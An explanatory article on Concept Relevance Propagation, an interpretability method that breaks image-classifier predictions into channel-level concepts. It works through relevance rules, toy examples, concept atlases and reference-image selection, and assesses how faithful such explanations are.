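# Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP): what its explanations show, and whether they reflect what a model uses

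## What is a CRP explanation, and what does it claim?

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) is a method for explaining why a neural network gave an input the label it did. Starting from the score of one class, it divides a prediction into the contributions of units inside the network, maps the part of the input that each contribution came from, and shows beside each unit a few example images meant to convey what the unit detects. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute whose explainable-AI group developed CRP, describes it as an extension of the group's older method, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP, 2015), which passes a class score back through a network layer by layer.

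CRP explanations combine pictures with short names such as "fur" or "red spot", and people can usually make sense of them. It is harder to tell whether the network computes its answer from the things those pictures and names suggest. To ask that question properly, we need to know what a CRP explanation consists of.

### An image classifier, forwards and backwards

An image classifier passes an image's pixels through a stack of layers, each of which processes the previous layer's output, and returns one number for each class. Achtibat and colleagues mostly tested CRP on convolutional networks, in which many of these layers consist of filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights that slides across the previous layer's output and produces a number at every position. The better the local pattern fits the weights, the higher the number. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and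 all the numbers from one filter form a channel. A layer with 512 filters therefore produces 512 maps for a photograph, each showing where one pattern appears.

Filters in the early layers tend to respond to edges, colours and textures, and those in later layers to more complex things, up to whole objects. A filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image, so CRP usually treats its channel as one concept, wherever it occurs in the image. Achtibat and colleagues present this as a simplifying assumption. Finally, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It converts the logits into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest logit.

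CRP goes through the same network in reverse. It takes the logit of one class, sets the outputs for all other classes to zero, and divides the remaining score among the neurons of the layer below, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed to it. It repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. The share that arrives at a neuron, a channel or a pixel is its relevance. The user can start from any class, including the predicted or the correct one, and the relevances depend on that choice.

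Relevance can also be negative, which means that a channel counted against the class. Achtibat and colleagues trained a network to classify photographs of faces as male or female and examined a photograph of a woman that it had classified correctly. Her clothing, near the bottom of the picture, received negative relevance. The two channels with negative relevance there had example images full of shirt collars, so the researchers concluded that the network had learned to associate collars with men. From a heatmap alone, one might have blamed the clothing's striking yellow colour instead.

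### Where and what

CRP tries to combine two older kinds of explanation. One kind, the local explanation, concerns a single prediction and usually takes the form of a heatmap (or "attribution map"), which colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the class score. A heatmap shows where in the image the evidence was, but not what the network extracted there. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates people's ages. For a small child, a young adult and a person over sixty, the heatmap marks the same region around the eyes. Differences appeared only when they examined the network's channels, which showed large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest face.

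A global explanation describes what a network has learned in general. The best-known kind is feature visualisation, which characterises a unit by images that make it respond strongly, either real photographs from a dataset or synthetic pictures. If the images for a channel all show dotted surfaces, they reveal something about that channel, but not whether it played any part in a given prediction. CRP combines the example images of global explanations with the backward pass of local ones, and is therefore described as "glocal".

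### One explanation in full

Achtibat and colleagues' main illustration is a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The network was a ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image classifier. It was first trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of varied, labelled photographs. They then trained it further on Caltech-UCSD Birds 200, which contains pictures of 200 bird species. It identified the correct species in 76% of test images.

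The ordinary heatmap for the flicker is strongest on the head, especially on the black eye and a red stripe. That is little help, because heatmaps for this kind of network highlight the head or upper body in almost every species of bird. The heatmap does not show whether the stripe's colour or its shape mattered, or how much the head contributed compared with the feathers.

For the CRP explanation, the authors ranked the channels of a layer in the middle of the network by their relevance to "Northern Flicker" and kept the top five. (They say they picked layers arbitrarily, for illustration.) For each channel, they ran the backward pass again and let relevance flow only through that channel. This yields a conditional heatmap, which shows the image regions through which the channel contributed to the class. Next to each heatmap they placed reference images, which are photographs in which the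 channel had been highly relevant, and blacked out everything except the part that mattered to the channel.

Two of the five channels, 210 and 130, have reference images with dotted textures, and their heatmaps cover the bird's torso. The authors named both "dots". They named channel 10 "red spot" because what remains visible in its reference images is always red, and its heatmap lies on the head. The heatmap of channel 187, "black eyes", also lies on the head, and its reference images show only black or brown eyes, including those of cats and dogs. The heatmap of channel 19, "stripes-like", lies on the wings. Measured by the total relevance in each channel's conditional heatmap, the dotted texture was the most relevant feature for the prediction, ahead of the features on the head. The authors also made a "concept atlas" by dividing the photograph into patches and colouring each by its most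 relevant channel. They found that "red spot" was also the second most relevant channel in the tail, where the feathers have a red streak.

To name the channels, Achtibat and colleagues first drew reference images only from the bird collection. Many of these images showed whole birds of the same species, which share so many features that a non-expert could hardly tell which one a channel responded to. Adding more varied photographs from ImageNet made it easier to see that channel 130 corresponded to small dots, about three pixels across, and channel 10 to red spots.

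### Four claims

A reader would conclude from this that the network called the bird a Northern Flicker mostly because of its dotted plumage, and also because of the red mark and dark eye on its head and the stripes on its wings. Anyone who offers that conclusion as an account of the network makes four separate claims.

- Contribution: the "dots" channels supplied a certain share of the Northern Flicker score, and it was larger than the share of "red spot".
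- Location: "dots" contributed through the torso, and "red spot" mainly through the head.
- Meaning: channels 210 and 130 detect dots, and channel 10 detects red spots.
- Coverage: these five channels, out of more than two hundred in the layer, account for the prediction.

Fraunhofer HHI describes CRP as showing which concepts a model has learned, how much each one contributes and precisely where it lies in the input. A fourth claim, that the concepts shown cover what the prediction rested on, usually goes unstated. People imply it when they show the top five channels and then describe them as the basis for the prediction.

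### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The paper is about systems that process language, but the distinction applies to any model. In its example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model may be worse than one that nobody believes.

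An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches a model, and if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation.

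The flicker explanation is very plausible, since a birdwatcher would also point to the spotted underparts and the red on the head. By Jacovi and Goldberg's rule, this agreement is no evidence about the network, which could have learned to recognise flickers by something else, such as the kind of tree they sit on.

They also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be wrong somewhere, and a critic can always find a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. CRP gives another reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since some of the four claims can be true while others are false.

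### How each claim can fail while the others hold

The contributions can be wrong even if the five flicker channels do carry the prediction between them, the names fit and the heatmaps fall in the right places. CRP needs a rule for dividing a score among the neurons below, and several such rules exist. Achtibat and colleagues note that users can also substitute other backward-pass methods, which measure the model differently. If "dots" outranks "red spot" under one rule but not under another, at least one of the rankings is wrong about what the channels did, and the pictures would not reveal the error.

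The location can be wrong without affecting the contribution because CRP computes the two at different points of the backward pass. It fixes a channel's total relevance at the channel's own layer, then propagates that relevance through the earlier layers to the pixels to draw the heatmap. The method is designed to keep the total constant, so the pixels will add up to the right amount even if the relevance is spread over the wrong parts of the image. Achtibat and colleagues give no case of a heatmap that is plainly in the wrong place, but some of their heatmaps are ambiguous. For a photograph of a lamp shade, they could not tell from the heatmaps whether three of the top five channels belonged to the brushy texture of the shade or to its bottom edge.

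Of the claims in a CRP explanation, the meaning given to a channel depends most on the observer. Achtibat and colleagues write that assigning a meaning to a unit is "often subjective and depends on the human observer". One channel's reference images included a bird with a vivid red dot on its head and a drilling machine with a bright blue spark, and they admit in a footnote that these eye-catching details distracted them too. After cropping the images and computing heatmaps for the channel, they found that it responded to the stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks on the right of the machine. Had they named the channel after the red dot, its relevance score and its heatmap in any new image would have been exactly the same. In the flicker example, one caption in the supplement swaps two names in an obvious slip, calling channel 10 "dots" and channel 130 "red spot". The network's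 numbers are compatible with either labelling, and only the reference images show which one is right.

The paper's own examples give the most cause for doubt about coverage, because the leading channels don't account for everything the heatmap marks as relevant. In one example, a network labelled a picture "tabby cat", and Achtibat and colleagues examined a layer with 512 channels. The most relevant channel, which they interpret as cat heads and fur, holds 5.8% of the total relevance. The heatmap also put a little relevance on the flowers at the bottom of the picture, which the leading channels gave no hint of. When the researchers ranked channels for that region alone, they found one for flowerpots and one for pasture. In a picture of a hedge maze, four of the top five channels stood for stripes or parallel lines and the fifth for green grass. These fit a maze, but the ordinary heatmap also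 marked trees in the background and two corners of the image, and Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at further channels to account for them.

They are less careful with a photograph of a man standing in water, which the network correctly labelled "swimming trunk". The top five channels represented his upper body, skin and hair, and the water. They infer that the network was not really using the trunks, and call this a sign of a Clever Hans feature, one that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the class. They may be right, but the inference depends on the coverage claim, because the sixth-ranked channel, or thirty channels with a small share of the relevance each, could have detected the trunks.

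## How does CRP measure how much a channel contributed to a class?

CRP ranked "dots" ahead of "red spot" in the Northern Flicker explanation by repeating one kind of division at every layer of the backward pass. The division comes from LRP, and CRP adds a mask that controls which channels' shares the pass carries to lower layers. Both can be worked out by hand on a very small network.

### Dividing a score

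Take a network with three input pixels, whose values are 1, 3 and 2. Above them are three channels, each with a single neuron. "Fur" adds up the first two pixels, so its activation is 4. "Eye" copies the first pixel and has an activation of 1, and "grass" copies the third and has an activation of 2. The logit for "dog" is a weighted sum of the three channels, with weights 1, 2 and −0.5:

$$\text{dog} = 1 \times 4 + 2 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 5$$

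LRP writes $z_{ij}$ for the amount that a lower neuron $i$ feeds into an upper neuron $j$, which is the activation of $i$ times the weight between them. It writes $z_j$ for the sum of these amounts over all the neurons that feed into $j$. If neuron $j$ holds a relevance of $R_j$, then neuron $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

and the relevance of $i$ is everything it receives from the neurons above it. The pass starts by setting the relevance of the chosen class to its logit, which is 5 here. "Fur" supplied 4 of the 5, so its relevance is 4. "Eye" gets 2 and "grass" gets −1.

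So far the rule has only returned the terms of the sum, but one layer down it divides each channel's relevance among the pixels that contributed to it. The 4 in "fur" came from the first two pixels in the ratio 1 to 3, so they receive 1 and 3. The 2 in "eye" goes to the first pixel, and the −1 in "grass" goes to the third. Adding up each pixel's shares gives the ordinary heatmap, (3, 3, −1).

Most neurons in an image classifier also apply a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. LRP passes relevance through a ReLU unchanged. A neuron whose output is zero contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance.

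The heatmap adds up to 5, as do the relevances of the three channels. This is no accident, because the shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ that any one neuron hands down add up to 1:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j \sum_i \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} = \sum_j R_j$$

In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues call this property conservation and list it as one of three properties they connect with faithfulness. The other two are that relevance depends on both the input and the model's use of it, and that the sign of the relevance is meaningful. They acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation or of the rules it must obey.

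Conservation doesn't ensure that a channel's relevance corresponds to its impact on the prediction, although Achtibat and colleagues write that it does. Any rule whose shares add up to 1 conserves the total, even one that ignores the network's weights. If we split the dog score evenly among the three channels, each gets 1.67 and the total is still 5, but "grass" now counts in favour of "dog".

In real networks the total is not quite constant either, because most neurons add a learned constant, called a bias, to their sum. Samek and colleagues count the bias in the denominator as if it were another input, and the relevance assigned to it is not passed on to the pixels. Suppose "fur" had a bias of −2, so that it responded only when its two pixels added up to more than 2. Its activation would fall to 2, and so would its relevance for "dog". The pixels contribute 1 and 3 to a sum that the bias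 reduces to 2, so they receive one half and three halves of the relevance, which is 1 and 3. The heatmap for "fur" would then add up to 4, twice the channel's own relevance, and the bias would receive the remaining −2. Achtibat and colleagues leave biases out of their formulas and say that one can measure a channel's relevance by adding up its heatmap at any lower layer. When neurons have biases, it is safer to read the relevance at the channel itself.

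### Following one channel

To explain a single channel, CRP multiplies the relevance of every channel in the layer by 1 or 0 before passing it down. With $m_j = 1$ for the channels the user has chosen and $m_j = 0$ for the rest, the rule becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \, m_j R_j$$

If the mask keeps only "fur", the heatmap is (1, 3, 0). For "eye" it is (2, 0, 0), and for "grass" it is (0, 0, −1). The three sum to the ordinary heatmap, (3, 3, −1), where the first two pixels have the same value. The conditional heatmaps show that the second pixel mattered only through "fur" and the first mostly through "eye".

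In a convolutional layer, the mask switches all of a channel's neurons on or off together, and the channel's relevance is the sum of their relevances. One ordinary backward pass therefore gives the relevance of every channel in every layer, and CRP needs more passes only to draw the heatmaps. On VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, Achtibat and colleagues computed an explanation with heatmaps for the most relevant channels in under a second. Heatmaps for all 512 channels of a layer took 8 to 12 seconds, depending on the graphics card.

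A photograph of a dog illustrates the benefit. The eye looks more important than the fur in the ordinary heatmap, but the fur channel had the larger total relevance. The eye's relevance falls on a small patch of pixels, so the heatmap shows it in a strong colour, while the same amount spread over the whole coat looks pale.

Users can set several conditions at once. Conditions in the same layer act like a logical OR, so selecting both "fur" and "eye" gives the sum of their heatmaps, (3, 3, 0). Conditions in different layers act like an AND, so selecting "dog" at the output and "fur" in a lower layer keeps only the relevance that went from "dog" through "fur". Layers without conditions let all relevance through. The logical terms are only approximate. OR adds relevance, so positive relevance from one channel can cancel negative relevance from another at the same pixel. AND selects a route through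 the network and does not check whether two features appear together in the image.

The class is the first of these conditions. If we add a second class, "lawn", with weights 0, 0 and 2.5, its logit is also 5. All of its relevance goes to "grass", and its heatmap is (0, 0, 5). "Fur" still has an activation of 4, but its relevance to "lawn" is 0. A channel's activation depends only on the image, whereas its relevance also depends on the class.

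LRP explains one logit at a time, but a prediction depends on how the logits compare. "Dog" and "lawn" are tied at 5, so a network with only these two classes would give each a probability of 50%. In the explanation of "dog", "grass" has the smallest relevance of the three channels, −1. If we remove "grass", the logit for "dog" rises to 6 and the logit for "lawn" falls to 0, which raises the probability of "dog" to 99.8%. No other channel affects the gap between the two classes as much. Understanding why a network predicted one class over another therefore requires looking at the explanations for both.

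Relevance also scales with the logit from which the pass starts, so a channel with relevance 4 in one image and 2 in another didn't necessarily matter twice as much in the first. Dividing by a total removes this effect, but the percentages depend on which total is used. Dividing by the logit gives 80% for "fur", 40% for "eye" and −20% for "grass". To compare images from different collections, Achtibat and colleagues instead divide by the sum of the absolute relevances, which would give 57%, 29% and −14%.

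### What the plain rule estimates

Under the rule used so far, a neuron's relevance in a ReLU network equals its activation times the gradient of the class score with respect to that activation. The gradient is the rate at which the score would change if the activation changed slightly.

We can show this by starting at the output and working down. At the output, the relevance is the logit itself, and the gradient of the logit with respect to itself is 1, so the statement holds. Now suppose that it holds in some layer, which means that every neuron $j$ there has $R_j = a_j g_j$, where $a_j$ is its activation and $g_j$ its gradient. If the neuron is active, its activation equals its sum, $a_j = z_j$, and the two cancel:

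$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$, and the sum runs over the active neurons. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient for neuron $i$, so the statement holds in the layer below and every layer below it. It also holds with biases, as long as $z_j$ includes them. In the small network, the score for "dog" rises by 3 for each unit added to the first pixel (1 through "fur" and 2 through "eye"). Multiplying this by the pixel's value of 1 gives 3, the same relevance that the rule assigned.

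Under the plain rule, a channel's relevance is a first-order estimate of how much the score would fall if the channel were removed. Removing a channel sets all its activations to zero. If the score kept changing at its current rate as they fell to zero, it would drop by activation times gradient, summed over the channel's positions, and this sum is the channel's relevance. The estimate is exact in the example because the score is a weighted sum of the channels' activations. Removing "fur" lowers the score for "dog" from 5 to 1.

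The estimate is no longer exact when there are ReLUs between the channel and the score. Suppose that "fur" and "eye" feed into a further channel, "animal", which adds them up with a bias of −4, and that the dog score is five times "animal". With "fur" at 4 and "eye" at 1, "animal" is 1 and the score is 5. The plain rule gives "fur" a relevance of 20 and "eye" a relevance of 5, with −20 going to the bias. But removing either channel brings "animal" to zero and the score from 5 to 0, so the rule ranks "fur" far above "eye" although both matter equally. The estimate for "fur" is too high because it assumes that the score keeps falling after the ReLU's output has reached zero.

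No choice of rule fixes this completely. Removing "fur" lowers the score by 5, and so does removing "eye", but the whole score is only 5. A method that conserves the score by dividing it between the two channels therefore can't give 5 to each. When channels work only in combination, their shares can't all match the effects of removing them. Samek and colleagues make a related point with the function $x \cdot y$, whose two inputs matter only jointly. If two channels instead detect the same thing and either would be enough, removing just one doesn't change the score, even though both contributed to it.

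The estimate's accuracy should therefore depend on how much of the network lies between the channel and the output. In a ResNet34, the final feature maps reach the logits through an average and one weighted sum, so the plain rule gives each channel's exact contribution. The flicker channels, however, come from a layer followed by more than a dozen convolutions.

### Why practice uses other rules

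Gradients are also the plain rule's weakness. In deep ReLU networks they can vary erratically between nearly identical inputs, an effect known as gradient shattering, and the heatmaps become noisy as a result. Samek and colleagues recommend keeping the plain rule for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a network. Achtibat and colleagues follow the usual practice of combining three other rules, each for a different part of the network. Applied to the dog score, they divide it like this:

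| Rule | "Fur" | "Eye" | "Grass" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Epsilon (with ε = 0.25) | 3.81 | 1.90 | −0.95 | 4.76 |
| Z-plus | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |
| Flat | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Actual fall in the score on removal | 4 | 2 | −1 | |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant, ε, to the size of the denominator, which matters when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 4, 2 and −5.9, which add up to 0.1. The plain rule would assign these inputs relevances of 40, 20 and −59. With ε = 1, the rule assigns them about 3.6, 1.8 and −5.4. These add up to only about 0.09, so most of the neuron's relevance is lost. The loss is deliberate because it reduces the influence on the explanation of neurons whose inputs largely cancel.

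The epsilon rule's effect depends on the size of ε. Julia-XAI's *Concept Relevance Propagation*, the guide to an implementation for the Julia programming language, sets ε to one millionth, which does little except prevent division by zero. Samek and colleagues used 0.001 for the part of a network that processed questions in English.

Under the z-plus rule, only positive contributions count, both in the share and in the total:

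$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, z_{kj})} R_j$$

The z-plus rule prevents the blow-up altogether, because nothing in its denominator can cancel. Samek and colleagues argue that in a stack of convolutions it is hard to determine each pixel's positive or negative effect, and more practical to give relevance to a group of pixels together. But the rule discards evidence against the class. "Grass" lowered the dog score by 1, and the rule gives it a relevance of 0.

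The flat rule spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs, ignoring the weights and activations. The 4 in "fur" would be split into 2 for each of its two pixels. Achtibat and colleagues use this rule only in the first convolutional layer, where it smooths the heatmap and makes it independent of how the pixel values were rescaled beforehand. Using it there doesn't change the relevance of any channel in a higher layer, only how that relevance is distributed over the image.

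The full combination uses the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers at the top of the network, the flat rule for the first convolution, and the z-plus rule for the other convolutions. The Julia guide applies the same recipe to a small classifier of handwritten digits and runs CRP on its last convolutional layer. Only pooling and fully connected layers lie above that layer, and ε is one millionth, so the channel scores there are practically equal to gradient times activation. This doesn't hold for the flicker scores, because they passed through many z-plus layers first. Although both are CRP relevances, only the digit scores directly estimate the effect of removing a channel.

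The recipe also limits what a negative score can mean, because a z-plus layer never changes the sign of the relevance it passes down. The negative relevance of the shirt collars in the face classifier, a VGG-16, must therefore have originated in that network's three fully connected layers. A ResNet34 has only one fully connected layer, at the end. If a channel in the middle of a ResNet34 worked against a class by suppressing a later, supportive channel, the z-plus rule would give it no negative relevance for doing so. Signed relevance is one of the three properties that Samek and colleagues ask for, yet they suggest z-plus in every hidden layer as the default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no constant to tune. They add that it tends to be too unselective on a typical image classifier.

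Samek and colleagues call the theory behind these choices Deep Taylor Decomposition. Each rule compares a neuron's inputs with a reference point and credits each input with its distance from that point times the slope. For the plain rule, the reference is close to all inputs being zero. For the epsilon rule, it is nearer to the actual inputs, and it gets nearer as the neuron's activation gets smaller. In the neuron that summed to 0.1, with ε = 1, the reference is 91% of the way from zero to the actual inputs, so only 9% of the relevance remains to hand down. The z-plus rule also fits the theory, but the flat rule does not. Most of the rules are therefore more than ad hoc fixes, but the theory doesn't determine which reference point is correct, and a different one gives a different ranking.

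These rules can also give different scores to two networks that compute exactly the same function. If two identical copies replace "eye", one connected to "dog" with a weight of 3 and the other with a weight of −1, the score for "dog" is still 5 for this image and is unchanged for every other image. The plain rule still gives the two copies 2 in total, but the z-plus rule now gives them 2.14 instead of 1.67, because it ignores the weight of −1. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that rule-based scores depend on how the network is built. They first rewrite it into an equivalent standard form, for instance by merging batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations, into the neighbouring convolutions.

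They also write that having to choose among rules burdens the user, and that well-tuned settings may be desirable. Samek and colleagues propose trying several combinations and keeping the best, if the task has an objective measure of quality. Without one, it is tempting to keep whichever setting produces the nicest pictures. Researchers also disagree about whether scores from such rules still depend much on what the network has learned.

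### Sums over regions and the concept atlas

Because conditional heatmaps divide a class score into amounts, one can add them up over any part of the image. For a region $\mathcal{I}$ and a channel $c$, the regional relevance is

$$R_{\mathcal{I}}(c) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} R_i(c)$$

where $R_i(c)$ is the value of the channel's heatmap at pixel $i$. In the small network, "fur" is the most relevant channel overall, with 4 against 2 for "eye". In the region that consists only of the first pixel, "eye" leads by 2 to 1.

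Achtibat and colleagues ranked the channels in one middle layer of a ResNet34 by how much they mattered at the beak and at the wing in a photograph of a white stork. At the beak, the top three channels were ones they had named "red spot", "red-orange" and "red". At the wing, they were "parallel lines", "finely lined" and "wooly". A ranking for the whole image would have mixed the two lists and probably left out some channels from each.

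The concept atlas does the same for every patch of the image at once. A segmentation algorithm groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches, called superpixels, and CRP adds up each channel's heatmap within each patch. The patch's colour shows which channel has the highest total, and dots over it show which has the second highest. One can also build the atlas from individual pixels, which shows smaller details but becomes noisy if many channels are involved.

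An atlas assigns every patch to the channel with the highest relevance there, even if that channel hardly mattered. The third pixel of the small network has 0 relevance through "fur", 0 through "eye" and −1 through "grass", so an atlas would have to assign it to "fur" or "eye", though neither has anything to do with that pixel. To avoid this, Achtibat and colleagues can leave out patches whose average relevance per pixel is below a tenth of the highest in the image.

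The colours also don't show how far the top channel was ahead. Among the flowers in the tabby cat photograph, the flowerpot channel led with 6.1% of the region's relevance, and the pasture channel followed with 5.4%. An atlas would colour the whole area as flowerpot, though nearly nine tenths of the relevance there came through the layer's 510 channels other than these two. An atlas is best used to decide where to look, and the regional sums to get the amounts.

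### Splitting a channel into lower-layer channels

A channel's name is often vague or surprising, so it helps to know which lower-layer channels contribute to the channel. To find them, CRP masks everything except the chosen channel, passes that channel's relevance down one layer, and stops there. It then adds up the relevance that arrives in each lower-layer channel and ranks those channels by how much they contributed to the chosen one, for this image and this class. Some earlier methods drew graphs of the connections between channels using the network's weights or averages over a class, so they couldn't describe a single prediction.

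The paper's example is a photograph of a bee eater, a colourful bird, which a VGG-16 network classified correctly. Achtibat and colleagues chose channel 102 in the last convolutional layer, which they had named "animal on branch", and traced it through the two layers below, keeping the two most relevant channels at each step. Some of these represented the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and others represented plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". The researchers conclude that in this image feathers, threads or fur, together with horizontal structures, were responsible for the channel's response, and that other combinations might activate it in other images. A second graph, for a leopard, broke down a channel called "animal in dry grassland", whose heatmap covered both the animal and its surroundings. Vegetation channels such as "bushy, strawy"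 contributed most, though one for dotted patterns also contributed. The graph fits the channel's name, and also shows that the channel responds to the scenery at least as much as to the leopard.

Drawing a graph with more than one step takes more than one backward pass. After the first step, the relevance of "animal on branch" is spread over many channels in the layer below. If the pass simply continued, each channel in the next layer down would receive the sum of the contributions from all of them. We could see how much "colorful threads" contributed to "animal on branch" overall, but not how much of that went through "colorful feathers" and how much through "wood (horizontal)". The first pixel of the small network had the same problem, because its relevance of 3 was the sum of 1 from "fur" and 2 from "eye". As before, CRP solves this by masking all but one of the leading channels, running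 a pass from that channel, and repeating this for each of the others.

With two channels per step, this takes one pass for the first step and two for the second. If every route through the network gets its own pass, the number of passes doubles with each further layer, so a graph from the top of a VGG-16 to the pixels would need thousands. In practice, the graphs cover two or three layers. Achtibat and colleagues say that they haven't fully explored the technique, and that the number of possible interactions quickly becomes too large to go through by hand.

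The graphs also depend on the propagation rule. Achtibat and colleagues write that sorting the lower-layer channels by relevance in ascending order would reveal those that contradict the chosen channel. This works with a signed rule such as epsilon, but they use z-plus for convolutions, which make up all the layers in the bee eater graph. Under z-plus, a channel receives exactly zero relevance wherever it inhibits "animal on branch". The graph would therefore show only the feathers and the wood, even if "animal on branch" responded to birds partly because another channel, such as one for wire fencing, was silent, or if a trace of fencing had weakened its response.

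## How are the images that stand for a concept chosen or generated?

The photographs beside each channel in a CRP explanation come from a dataset. Achtibat and colleagues select real images instead of synthesising them. They say that natural-looking, high-resolution images remain difficult to generate from a deep network, and that user studies found synthetic images more abstract and harder to interpret than real ones. They score every photograph in the dataset for the channel and show the top few, usually eight. The choice of score therefore determines which pictures readers see and use to name the channel.

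### Activation or relevance

The older way to score a photograph is by how strongly the channel responds to it, which is called activation maximisation, or ActMax. A channel has a neuron at every position in the image, so one has to turn many activations into a single number. One can either add up the activations $a_i(x)$ of the channel's neurons for an image $x$ or take the largest:

$$T^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x) \qquad T^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i a_i(x)$$

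Suppose a channel has four neurons, with activations of 9, 0, 0 and 0 in one photograph and 4, 4, 4 and 4 in another. The second photograph ranks higher by sum (16 to 9), but the first ranks higher by maximum (9 to 4). In general, ranking by sum favours images in which a pattern recurs or covers a large area, while ranking by maximum favours images with a single strong match, which may occupy only a small corner. If the activations are taken from before the ReLU, the sum also includes negative values, so a photograph with both strong matches and strong mismatches can score low.

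Achtibat and colleagues introduced relevance maximisation, or RelMax, together with CRP. It ranks photographs by how much the channel contributed to a class score, and it has the same two variants:

$$T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i R_i(x|\theta) \qquad T^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_i R_i(x|\theta)$$

Here $R_i(x|\theta)$ is the relevance of neuron $i$, and $\theta$ is the set of conditions on the backward pass, including the class it starts from.

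The two criteria can disagree even for a single unit. Suppose the unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations of two channels in the layer below, and the dataset contains only two photographs.

| Photograph | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | Relevance of $x_1$ | Relevance of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Photograph A activates both channels strongly, but their difference is negative, so the unit outputs 0 and passes no relevance down. For photograph B, the unit outputs 1. If its relevance is also 1, the plain rule assigns relevance 2 to the first channel and −1 to the second. ActMax represents the first channel with A, which activates it most, while RelMax picks B, where the channel helped to produce an output.

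RelMax works less well for the second channel. It selects A, where the channel contributed nothing, because the channel's relevance of 0 there is greater than its −1 in B. Under the z-plus rule, which Achtibat and colleagues use for most convolutions, the first channel has a relevance of 1 in B and the second has 0, so the two photographs tie for the second channel. RelMax can't select a good picture for a channel that only inhibits. Most channels feed many later ones and probably support something, but RelMax will illustrate them only in that supporting role.

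Activation and relevance are only loosely correlated in real networks. Achtibat and colleagues averaged the activation and the relevance of each neuron in one channel of an intermediate ResNet layer and found a correlation of 0.11 between the two. For a single, strongly activating neuron, the correlation across images was 0.55. Their conclusion that images chosen by relevance are "guaranteed to play an important role in the model's decision process" is too strong. Sorting a dataset by relevance always produces eight top images, even for a channel that contributes almost nothing to any prediction, and the relevance scores themselves depend on the propagation rules.

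### From a dataset to eight small pictures

To rank the images in a dataset, one runs each image forwards through the network once and passes relevance backwards once. This gives the activation and relevance of every channel in every layer, so one run over the dataset is enough to rank the images for all channels. Achtibat and colleagues ranked the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet for all 4,224 channels in the 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16. This took 21 minutes on one graphics card and 27 minutes on a slower one. Cropping and masking the chosen images took another 28 minutes on the faster card and 50 on the slower one. These steps are needed only once for each network and dataset. Explaining a new image then takes less than a second, because the reference images only need to be looked up.

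Relevance scales with the logit, so RelMax favours images with high classification scores, even over images in which the channel supplied a larger share of the score. Achtibat and colleagues consider this an advantage as long as all the images resemble the training data, because it filters out images that the network handles poorly.

Ranking reference images by relevance favours those with high logits, which becomes a problem when the images come from outside the model's own dataset. For the bird classifier in the Northern Flicker example, the researchers added ImageNet photographs to make the channels easier to name. The classifier gave few of these a high logit for any bird species, so the unadjusted rankings consisted mostly of birds. When the researchers divided each relevance by the sum of absolute relevances in its layer, more ImageNet photographs appeared and the common feature was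 easier to see. But a bird classifier will assign some species even to a photograph of a lorry, and after normalisation that prediction counts as much as a confident one about a real bird. Achtibat and colleagues therefore advise caution when combining normalised scores with classes that don't come from the images' labels.

#### One set of images for each class

A channel's relevance depends on the class being explained, so a channel can have a separate set of reference images for each class it contributes to. Starting the backward pass from the same class for every image and ranking the images by the channel's relevance gives the set for that class. Averaging the channel's relevance by class shows which classes it is most relevant to.

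Channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 contributes most, on average, to "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". Its top eight images overall come from many different classes. Red things are common among them, but the variety is distracting. When Achtibat and colleagues split the images by class, they found berries for "strawberry", red stripes for "ambulance", and the red fleshy growths on the bird's head for "hen". Channel 209 in the same layer contributes most to "thimble", "limpkin" (a speckled wading bird) and "chain mail". All three have a regular texture of dots, though few people would group them together.

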